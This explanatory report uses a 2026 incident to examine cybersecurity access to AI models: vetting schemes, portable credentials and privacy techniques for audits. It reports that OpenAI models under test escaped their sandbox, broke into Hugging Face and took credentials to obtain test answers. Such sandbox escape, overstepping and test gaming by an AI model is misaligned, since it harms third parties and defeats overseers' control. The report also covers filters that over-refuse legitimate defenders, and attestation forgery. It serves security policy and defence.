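In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the company's computers process user uploads, which let it run its own code there. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent then took control of the underlying machine, collected the company's cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend.

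Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, so that it could work out the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Staff first tried hosted models, which refused because the providers' filters, as Hugging Face put it, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the log, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

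Hugging Face probably lost little ability by switching, since NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking skills as similar to those of the hosted Opus 4.6.

Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI was testing how well the models could build attacks, and had left off the filters it uses on its public products to measure their full ability. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to limit their internet access. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Filters therefore blocked the defender but not the attacker. Better checks on customers would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the models internally.

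Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for giving vetted security staff looser safeguards than the public gets. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the scheme in February, five months before the break-in. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. If OpenAI's were among them, enrolling earlier might have prevented the refusals.

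### What filters cost honest users

In June, Anthropic said it was not yet releasing its strongest hacking model widely because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It added that making such safeguards precise as well was a major challenge. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the filters on its public models "block most cyber work", and the company is still trying to reduce wrongful blocks on people writing secure code. The public can, however, use these models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts.

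When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests about security, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others. It stops 950 malicious requests and lets 50 through, but it also blocks 49,950 legitimate ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are malicious. The provider could make the filter less sensitive, but more attacks would then get through.

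These figures are invented, and it is hard to say how realistic they are. OpenAI's account of its scheme and Anthropic's rules for applicants describe the work that the filters block, but don't give the rate of wrongful refusals or the computing costs. Running a separate program over every request and answer costs the provider money and may make users wait longer for a reply.

The loss in the model's underlying skill is probably small. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security specialists, mainly to refuse less often, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every hacking test. But a user can get no useful help from the model, as happened to Hugging Face, or have a long task spoiled by interruptions.

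### Three companies and a government list

TechInformed reported that in April OpenAI was extending its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access and compared responses to the same request at different levels. When asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for approved defenders wrote the code. When asked to try the attack on a live website, the approved defenders' version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is meant for people such as penetration testers (who break into systems with the owner's permission), went ahead.

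Anthropic replaced its single level of approval with three tiers in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains what each one allows:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each.
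- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government.

Z.ai also vetted organisations, but only briefly. It announced that selected security partners would first evaluate GLM-5.3 "in controlled settings" (quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Organisations applied through a Google Form, which Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* reproduces as a demonstration. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also reserved sensitive attack-building features for vetted partners. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could enforce that restriction only on people using its own service.

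The US government has its own list of partners. Under an executive order from June, companies can give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government would not publish the list. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify (*Scoop*, 2026). Companies badly want to be on the list, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

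| Scheme | Who can join | What they get | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three | Fewer blocks, depending on the tier | Extortion, mass destruction of data and other banned uses |
| OpenAI | Vetted individuals and organisations | More precise filters, or a more permissive model | Credential theft, deploying malware, attacks on other people's systems |
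| Z.ai | Selected security partners | GLM-5.3 before the weights were public | Nothing that Z.ai could enforce on downloaded copies |
| US government | "Trusted partners" on an unpublished list | Early access to new models | Unpublished |

### Whether approval carries over

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to accept the other's vetting. Escape, which sells security testing, announced that it had joined both schemes in the same month, and presented these as separate achievements. Anthropic's detailed public list of the evidence it wants from applicants does not include approval by another AI company. Anthropic's own approval does not even carry over between one customer's accounts if Anthropic treats them as belonging to separate organisations.

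Anthropic does rely on checks by other organizations, though. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing that it belongs to FIRST, an international association of security teams, or holds an accreditation such as CREST. In-house teams can offer security certificates and their members' professional qualifications. The security industry therefore already has institutions that decide who is competent and legitimate, and AI companies trust some of them. The companies lack a common way to combine such evidence and share the result.

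The US government could end up filling that gap. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that if companies need official approval for their lists of partners, the White House in practice controls who gets the best models. One approval might then give an organisation access to several companies' models. But a secret list with unpublished criteria is a poor basis for a standard, because an organisation cannot prepare to meet criteria it has not seen or appeal against a decision without knowing the reasons. A hospital in Spain or a bank in Kenya would also have good reason not to want its access to depend on Washington.

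### A credential that several providers could accept

A portable credential would be a signed digital record that a defender obtains once and shows to any provider that trusts the issuer. OpenAI says that wider access depends on greater confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. OpenMined proposed much the same evidence for the Hugging Face case. In the structured transparency framework, the missing guarantee is called "input verification". No such credential seems to exist yet, but a workable one would need at least these nine parts.

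| Part | What it settles | How it might look for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who checked the holder | An accredited security body |
| Verified identity | Which organisation and person hold it | Hugging Face and a named investigator |
| Proof of control | Whether the holder runs the system concerned | Log entries signed by the company's servers |
| Purpose | What the work is for | Investigating a break-in |
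| Scope | What the model may do | Explain attack code, but write no new attacks |
| Expiry | When permission ends | After two weeks |
| Revocation | How to cancel it early | A shared list that providers check |
| Audit | Who can review its use | Request records that an auditor may inspect |
| Liability | Who answers for misuse | Hugging Face for its staff, the issuer for careless checks |

The issuer would check the organisation's identity and sign the credential with a secret key. A provider could confirm the signature with a matching public key, much as a web browser confirms that a website is genuine. When sending a log to a model, the investigator would use their own key to prove that the credential belonged to them. The provider would then check the expiry date, the revocation list and the evidence about the log, and set its filters to suit the scope.

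Most of this technology is familiar, but proving control is the hard part because an intruder may control the same machines. The agent that attacked Hugging Face had taken over servers and collected credentials, so it might have been able to sign false log entries or request the analysis itself. The investigator's key would have to be stored where the intruder could not reach it, such as on a physical security key that a person has to touch.

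Current schemes do more to establish who the user is than who owns the system being tested. Anthropic asks some applicants to run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it, but the account they use to reach Claude may be unrelated to the network they want to test. Applicants for in-house red teams must also promise that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this does not verify individual requests. OpenAI's demonstration shows a request to attack a named website and includes no evidence that the user was entitled to attack it, although OpenAI has additional controls on the accounts that can make such requests.

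A narrow scope would make mistakes less serious. Explaining what an attack did is usually less dangerous than writing a better one, so a provider could accept weaker evidence that the user is a defender. The two requests can be hard to tell apart, because an attacker might present unfinished attack code as part of a log and ask why it failed. Even so, a provider that had to choose between refusing the whole log and giving full access to a hacking model would benefit greatly from an option in between.

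### What a credential could change

In the earlier example of a million requests, suppose 80% of the legitimate requests carried a credential, but only 1% of the malicious ones did. If the provider let requests with a credential through unfiltered, 799,200 legitimate requests and 10 malicious ones would pass, leaving 199,800 legitimate and 990 malicious requests to filter. Because the filter would affect far fewer honest people, the provider could accept a stricter one that catches 98% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the legitimate ones. It would miss about 20 malicious requests, so about 30 would get through in total, and it would wrongly block 19,980 legitimate requests.

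| Arrangement | Malicious requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter for everyone | 50 | 49,950 |
| Stricter filter for everyone | 20 | 99,900 |
| Credentials, with the original filter for the rest | 60 | 9,990 |
| Credentials, with the stricter filter for the rest | 30 | 19,980 |

The final arrangement is better than the original filter on both counts, so the provider's trade-off was artificial. All the extra safety comes from the stricter filter. Issuing credentials without changing the filter would have let more malicious requests through than before.

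The result is sensitive to how many attackers obtain credentials. If a share c of the malicious requests carry one, the number that get through is

1,000 × [c + 0.02 × (1 − c)] = 20 + 980c

This reaches 50, the number without credentials, when c is about 3.1%. At that point credentials no longer improve safety, although the provider still blocks far fewer honest requests. When c is 10%, about 118 malicious requests get through, more than twice as many as without credentials.

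Providers can raise that limit by continuing to filter requests from approved users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Suppose a light filter caught half of the malicious requests with credentials and wrongly blocked 1% of the legitimate ones. The safety gain would then last until about 6% of malicious requests carried a credential. The provider would wrongly block about 28,000 requests in all, still well below the original 49,950.

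The example also treats all malicious requests as equally harmful. A criminal who makes the effort to get a credential probably has more ambitious plans than one who types a crude request into a public chatbot. If so, the real limit would be below 3%.

### Theft and dishonest insiders

At the 3.1% limit, only about 31 malicious requests carry a credential, and one person with a stolen credential could send that many in an afternoon. The example depends more on how quickly somebody notices a theft than on how many credentials thieves steal. A provider could limit the damage by capping requests, tying the credential to approved devices and watching for work outside the credential's scope.

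Anthropic's rules suggest that it takes theft seriously. Members of the lowest tier must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will have to stop using them and adopt phishing-resistant logins, which OpenAI also requires. These measures make theft harder but give little protection if an intruder takes over a computer where an approved person is already logged in.

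An insider already has access and does not have to steal it. Anthropic asks organisations in its two higher tiers to attest that they carry out background checks, and it limits the number of users, which should make each one easier to supervise. But Anthropic relies on what the organisations tell it, and a background check will not identify an employee who turns to crime later. Permission to attack systems is more useful to a dishonest insider than permission to read logs, which is a good reason to give most security staff only the narrower permission.

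Portable credentials would make a theft or a careless approval more damaging. A stolen OpenAI login gives a thief no access to Anthropic today, but a stolen credential that every provider accepted would give access to all of them. Attackers would also apply to the least careful issuer, so each provider's security would depend on the weakest issuer it trusted. A shared list of revoked credentials would reduce these risks. At present, a company that OpenAI expels for misuse may keep its approval from Anthropic unless the two providers share information. With a common list, other providers could block the company within minutes of one provider discovering the misuse.

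Credentials would work only if someone had an incentive to issue them carefully and to revoke them. An issuer that earns a fee from every applicant and faces no penalty when one turns out to be a criminal will tend to approve too many. One that faces unlimited damages may approve only large, famous companies. The best compromise would probably be to make issuers liable only for careless checks, which would require a written standard for what a careful check involves.

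### Privacy

Vetted users generally have to accept more surveillance. Anthropic requires data retention from members of its programme to look for misuse, except for some organisations with an existing exemption. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the arrangement as a bargain in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters.

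This trade-off is especially bad for a company dealing with a break-in, because its logs may contain customers' data, working passwords and evidence of a weakness it has not yet fixed. With a credential, Hugging Face might have been able to use a hosted model to read its logs, but it would still have had to send them to someone else. Anthropic is preparing a service that would partly help by letting eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control.

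If an issuer saw every use of a credential, it would learn which companies were investigating break-ins, and when. Providers can prevent this by checking signatures themselves and downloading the whole revocation list, so they never ask the issuer about a particular customer. A credential could also state that its holder is an approved investigator without giving a name. Somebody would still need a way to recover the name after serious misuse, or the audit and liability rules would be useless.

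### Small defenders

In the worked example, honest users are better off on average, but those without credentials are worse off. The original filter would have blocked 5% of their requests (9,990), while the stricter one blocks 10% (19,980). A provider could avoid most of this increase by making the filter only slightly stricter. If it caught 96% of the malicious requests without credentials, about 50 malicious requests would get through in total, as before.

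Requiring credentials would favour large organisations. A large bank has a security department, certificates and lawyers to fill in the forms. A school, a charity or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have none of these, and may also be more likely to need a model's help. Anthropic has made some allowance for this by letting individuals apply for Defense Access, and it aims to answer within two days. But the programme is not available on the free plan, and individuals must show a government photo ID.

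The higher tiers are harder to reach. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with suitable certificates and recent evidence of its work for a client. Anthropic says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest security team could fail because of where it is based.

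Some companies try to reach small defenders without vetting each one. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that supplies its models to security firms, which use them to protect their customers. Anthropic allows approved firms to offer similar services, but the customers may not give the model instructions or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering regular free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help organisations that run power, water and transport systems.

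Intermediaries are probably the best option for an organisation with no security staff, which would not know how to use a hacking model itself. They suit a small but skilled team less well, since it has to work through another company and may have to pay to do so. An issuer could help such teams by accepting references from established security groups, charging little or nothing, and approving people before an emergency. A standard would therefore need to set out several ways to prove the same thing, so that an expensive certificate is never the only option.

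How strict the checks should be also depends on what attackers can get without them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can already carry out some complex attacks. If a hosted model is about as capable as GLM-5.3, turning away a small defender to keep criminals out achieves very little, because the criminals can use GLM-5.3 instead. Strict vetting makes more sense for hosted models that are well ahead of any downloadable model, and providers could relax it as open models catch up.

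## Whether models and data can be used and inspected without being handed over

Outside testing of AI models raises the same problem Hugging Face has, because one side must show the other a secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that either the AI company gives an evaluator its weights and risks losing them, or the evaluator sends its questions to the company and risks giving away the test. OpenMined's alternative depends on letting people use models and data without possessing them. Engineers can already do this for a small hosted model with little extra computing, provided everyone trusts the chip makers and usually a cloud company too. They are much further from doing it for the data inside a model.

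### Five guarantees

The theory behind this is structured transparency, a framework that lists the guarantees needed to use information for one purpose without exposing it for others. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it.

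They describe three obstacles. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can reuse it as they like. The bundling problem is that sharing one fact often means sharing others, as when a driver shows her whole licence to prove her age. The recursive oversight problem is that an appointed inspector sees everything, so somebody has to watch the inspector.

Suppose an outside auditor wants to test a company's secret model on 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons. The framework's five guarantees would cover the following.

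| Guarantee | What it means in the audit | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The model answers the questions, but the company cannot read them and the auditor cannot copy the weights | One side has to give up its secret |
| Output privacy | The results tell each side only what both agreed to reveal | The company works out the questions from a detailed list of failures |
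| Input verification | The auditor can confirm that this is the model the company sells | The company submits a more cautious model for the test |
| Output verification | Both sides can confirm that the score came from the agreed test | Somebody invents or alters the score |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the test, repeat it or redirect the results alone | The company reruns the test until it likes the score |

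*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same list to AI governance and notes that not every case needs all five. The guarantees of privacy and verification can also conflict, since an inspector normally verifies something by looking at it. Cryptography eases this conflict. For example, a company can publish a hash of its weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and later show that the audited model has the same hash.

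NVIDIA already signs a list of such hashes for the models in its catalogue, using a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing, so people who download a model can confirm where it came from. Customers of a hosted model have no files to check, so a provider could switch them to a weaker model without telling them. Under a draft specification by Sharif, providers would sign each answer together with a record of the model that produced it, but this is one person's proposal and no standards body has adopted it.

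### How the techniques work

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave stores in memory, so an administrator who copies that memory cannot read it. Remote attestation lets a distant party, such as an auditor, check which software is running inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that only the chip holds. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against that of the code she approved. If both match, she encrypts her questions so that only this enclave can read them, and the company does the same with its model's weights.

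Enclaves provide input privacy and output verification, and they help with flow governance because they can be set to run only code that both sides approved. NVIDIA measured a slowdown of less than 5% when using enclaves on its H100 chip, so a test that normally takes 100 hours would take at most about 105.

That figure is for a single chip, and the largest models need many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3, at about 750 gigabytes, would need at least ten. The chips would have to encrypt what they send to one another, and the timing of their messages might still reveal something about the model. Systems that cannot yet use such chips confidentially face a lower limit on model size. Slides published by USENIX (2026) list speed and memory as significant obstacles above 20 billion parameters.

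Secure multi-party computation needs no special chip. Each party splits its secret into random-looking parts, and the parties calculate with those parts. Suppose companies A, B and C want to know how many serious misuse cases they had in total, but none will reveal its own count. Each company splits its count into three numbers whose sum has the same last two digits as the count, keeps one and gives one to each of the others.

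| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count (12) | 55 | 81 | 76 | 12 |
| B's count (7) | 30 | 44 | 33 | 07 |
| C's count (20) | 91 | 8 | 21 | 20 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 76 | 33 | 30 | 39 |

Each company adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers give the correct total of 39, although no company has seen another's count. Because every company has to take part, the method provides flow governance as well as input privacy.

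Multiplying secrets is harder than adding them because the parties have to exchange more messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token it produces. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages by letting one computer calculate directly on encrypted data, but Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks.

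Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. In a standard example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. He ends up convinced without learning which ball is red. An AI company could publish a fingerprint of its weights and prove that a certain answer came from them without revealing the weights themselves. This would provide input and output verification without relying on a chip maker, but producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

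None of these techniques limits what people can infer from a result. If A and B compare notes in the example above, they can subtract their own counts from 39 and learn C's. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. A procedure M for publishing a result is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of inputs D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set of possible results S,

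Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that no single entry changes the result much, so the result reveals little about that entry. Replacing one of the auditor's 1,000 questions can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. With ε = 1, the standard method would add noise averaging 0.1 points, which hardly matters. If she had only 20 questions, replacing one could change the score by 5 points, and the noise would also average 5 points. The protection weakens as more results are published, and ten results at ε = 1 guarantee no more protection than one at ε = 10.

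| Technique | Main guarantees | Main cost with a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | Input privacy, output verification | Under 5% more computing on one chip, plus trust in its maker |
| Multi-party computation | Input privacy, flow governance | A great many messages between the parties |
| Homomorphic encryption | Input privacy | Heavy computation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Input and output verification | Much more computing than the answer itself |
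| Differential privacy | Output privacy | Less accurate results |

Trask and Strahm write that the basic overhead of these technologies is comparable to that of HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites. That is reasonable for an enclave on one chip but hard to accept for homomorphic encryption, given what Trask wrote about it five years earlier. OpenMined's own audits of AI models have relied on enclaves.

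### Two trials of a private audit

OpenMined first tried to solve the auditor's problem in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that they replaced the real secrets with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Each organisation supplied a fake version of its asset in the same format, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it.

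The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. A realistic test would run for much longer, but participants would presumably also take longer to agree if the secrets were real.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud, with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an institute that studies and carries out AI audits, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, neither group could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

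*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the model "frontier class", which is generous, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in a family already more than a year old, and it fitted on one H100. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score. The trial therefore showed that the method could work with real secrets, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

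The code was the hardest part of the trial, because Google's software for running the model and an evaluator's software for grading it may both contain trade secrets. If either side hides its code, the other side cannot rule out that the hidden part copies its data and sends it elsewhere. The solution in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al., 2026), the technical report on the trial, is to break the code into small pieces and restrict the hidden ones to an approved list of operations, none of which can reach the network, so that an auditor can approve the hidden code without reading it (MINT, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

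The trial fell short of that design. MINT reports that rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's private code was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also signed and verified the attestation reports, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published version, so AVERI relied partly on Google for its protection from Google.

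In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation and neither was a party to the test, but the trial involved no real secrets. The later trial did involve real secrets, but it had no independent checks. A company could have both by running its model on somebody else's cloud, if it were willing to send its weights there.

How much an evaluator gains from an enclave depends on how much it already trusts the company. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and promises not to keep logs had long protected outside evaluators' test questions. An enclave replaces part of those promises with protection the evaluator can check, which matters most to a government with classified questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had already criticized existing methods for doing especially little to protect the evaluator's privacy.

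Demand for private audits is likely to grow. MINT reports that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. According to MINT, the main expenses in the 2026 trial were legal agreements and code review, so a standard contract and list of permitted operations could save more than a faster chip.

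### What an auditor would still not know

Attestation can prove that certain software ran, but not that the software is safe. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful help in one of every 10,000 conversations of a certain kind. A test of 1,000 such conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If it does, even a perfectly private and verifiable audit would certify a perfect score. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weakness. It also notes that experts wrote the questions, so they are not real users' requests.

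The auditor also needs to know what she is testing. A company may put filters around a model before selling it, so the bare model in the enclave could behave worse than the product. The company could also replace the model a week after the test. Fingerprints and signed answers would reveal the replacement but would not show whether the new model was safer.

Some dangers may be easier to find before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and later no longer be visible. Its MINT proposal would let outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. It would protect the developer's secrets by keeping the work on the developer's machines and limiting how much information could leave them.

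An investigator can also visit the company that holds the records. After the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT. They had to trust OpenAI to show them the right records, but they could follow up anything odd, which a test approved in advance does not allow. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and better cryptography would not have changed that.

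### Privacy for the customer

An enclave could also have let a hosted model read Hugging Face's logs without the provider's staff seeing them. Google has built such a service, Private AI Compute. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing it, but the review did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform.

Hiding requests from the provider makes misuse harder to investigate. Google's system includes safety modules, and an automatic filter can in principle run inside an enclave and block a request that no person sees. But if every request stayed hidden, human investigators could no longer notice, for example, that twenty accounts are working on parts of the same attack.

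One compromise would be to let staff see only the requests that the filter flags. In the earlier example, the original filter flagged 50,900 of the million security requests, so staff would see about 5% of the traffic and most customers would have much more privacy. But the filter would almost certainly have flagged Hugging Face's logs. A customer in that position would also need a credential that changed what the filter flagged.

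### Weights that run only on approved hardware

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard that would extend these controls to a customer's own computers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the Weight Custody Manifest is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. The customer receives the weights in encrypted form and has to obtain a key each time it launches the model:

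1. The program that will run the model asks a "key broker" for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the developer requires it, signs an attestation that covers the challenge, a hash of the program and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and confirms that nobody has revoked them. The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation.
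4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only that program can open it.

This would be a third arrangement, between hosting and publishing. The customer's data would stay where the customer wants it. The developer would keep two controls that it would lose by publishing the weights: it could refuse further keys if conditions change, and it could insist on a program that includes its filters, because the broker checks the program as well as the machine.

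Customers would gain privacy but little independence from the developer. They could not study the weights freely, retrain the model against the developer's wishes or keep using an old version after losing permission. Hugging Face could have kept its logs in-house, but a filter in the approved program might still have blocked them.

There is little evidence so far that the standard works. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. In the public demonstration, however, one ordinary program acts as both the broker and the customer's machine, using synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips, so a developer would still have to test the actual hardware.

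Even genuine hardware may be insecure. Pogorelec notes that a signature is valid whether it was made with an authorised key or with one that an attacker extracted from a chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. An attacker with an extracted signing key could forge an attestation, obtain the key to the weights and copy them. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues list several older kinds of attack on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use, and fault injection, which disturbs a chip until it makes an error that the attacker can use. They add that discovering these attacks helped engineers to improve later enclaves.

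Physical attacks matter more for the Weight Custody Manifest than for an audit in a guarded data centre, because the customer may own the machine and have months alone with it. Suppose 200 customers hold locked copies, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights through an attack or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. This level of protection may be good enough for a company that mainly fears losing sales, but it is a poor basis for distributing a model that would be dangerous if leaked.

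Everyone also has to trust the chip makers. If a manufacturer mishandled its signing keys, or its government forced it to misuse them, a false attestation could look genuine. Using an Intel processor with an NVIDIA graphics chip does not spread this risk, because a weakness in either may expose the weights. Multi-party computation would spread it, but its overhead makes it impractical for most work with large models. Even with a perfect enclave, a customer who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, so developers would still need to limit or monitor use.

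### Keeping sources separate

The examples so far have involved keeping a whole object secret, such as a set of weights or a list of questions. Attribution-based control is finer-grained and would let a hospital support some of a model's answers and decline to support others. OpenMined points out that the privacy techniques alone do not provide this. Hospitals can use them to train a model together without showing one another their records, but no hospital can then withdraw from a particular answer.

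OpenMined's position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, gives two reasons. The first is the copy problem, which is that whoever holds the finished model controls its use. The second is what the paper calls the addition problem, which is that training adds up small changes from every source in the same weights. If one hospital's data would set a weight to 0.2 and another's to 0.6, averaging gives 0.4, the same as for 0.1 and 0.7. Nobody can recover either hospital's share from the 0.4 alone, and a real model has billions of weights that change many times.

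Researchers have tried to trace answers back to training data afterwards, but the paper describes this as an unsolved problem because the possible paths multiply with every training step. It suggests concatenation instead, which keeps values from different sources, such as a 1 and a 6, side by side rather than combining them. A model that kept everything separate could not learn patterns that run across sources, so OpenMined's design includes a common part. The paper suggests that differential privacy could separate common from source-specific knowledge by filtering out whatever depends on a few sources. What remains would go into the common part.

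Several existing designs keep sources at least partly separate:

| Design | How it works | What a source can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (RETRO, ATLAS) | The model looks up passages in an outside database | Its passages, though not what the model learned in training |
| Teacher ensembles (PATE) | Each source trains its own small model, and the models vote | Its vote, while the vote is live |
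| Mixture of experts | A router sends each request to a few specialised parts of the model | Its own part, if one source trained that part |
| Merging (Git Re-Basin) | Sources train separate models, then combine the weights | Nothing, unless somebody merges the rest again |

The last design hardly belongs on the list, because merging the weights of separately trained models brings back the addition problem. The position paper cites Git Re-Basin as evidence that such models can be combined without losing accuracy. PATE protects privacy by adding noise to the vote, which hides each source's influence, but data owners who want to be paid need to show that influence. In its usual form, PATE also uses the votes to train a final "student" model, and a source cannot remove its vote from the student afterward.

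Retrieval looks the most practical, because deleting a document from a database is easy. It works well for facts that a model can look up, such as those in a newspaper report, but less well for skills that a model has to learn through training, such as reading a scan.

The measured losses in accuracy are small, but they come from simple tasks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, PATE reached 98.5% accuracy with privacy protection and 99.2% without. In another MNIST experiment, accuracy fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when researchers trained separate models on sources with different kinds of data and averaged the models. Data from hospitals and newspapers differ far more than the data from those sources did. Recognising a digit also takes much less knowledge than answering a medical question, so these results don't show how much accuracy a large divided model would lose.

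### A million times more data

The claim that attribution-based control could unlock a million times more data rests on a count of bytes. Trask and Strahm estimate that the world has digitised 180 zettabytes, while the largest training set they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was about 180 terabytes. The first figure is a billion times the second, so there would still be a million times more data if 99.9% of the bytes were useless or unavailable.

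Bytes are a poor measure of how much a model can learn from data. A two-hour film of 5 gigabytes takes up as much space as about 8,000 novels, and much of the world's storage holds duplicates, backups and readings from machines. Trask and Strahm offer no evidence that a thousandth of the world's stored data would be useful.

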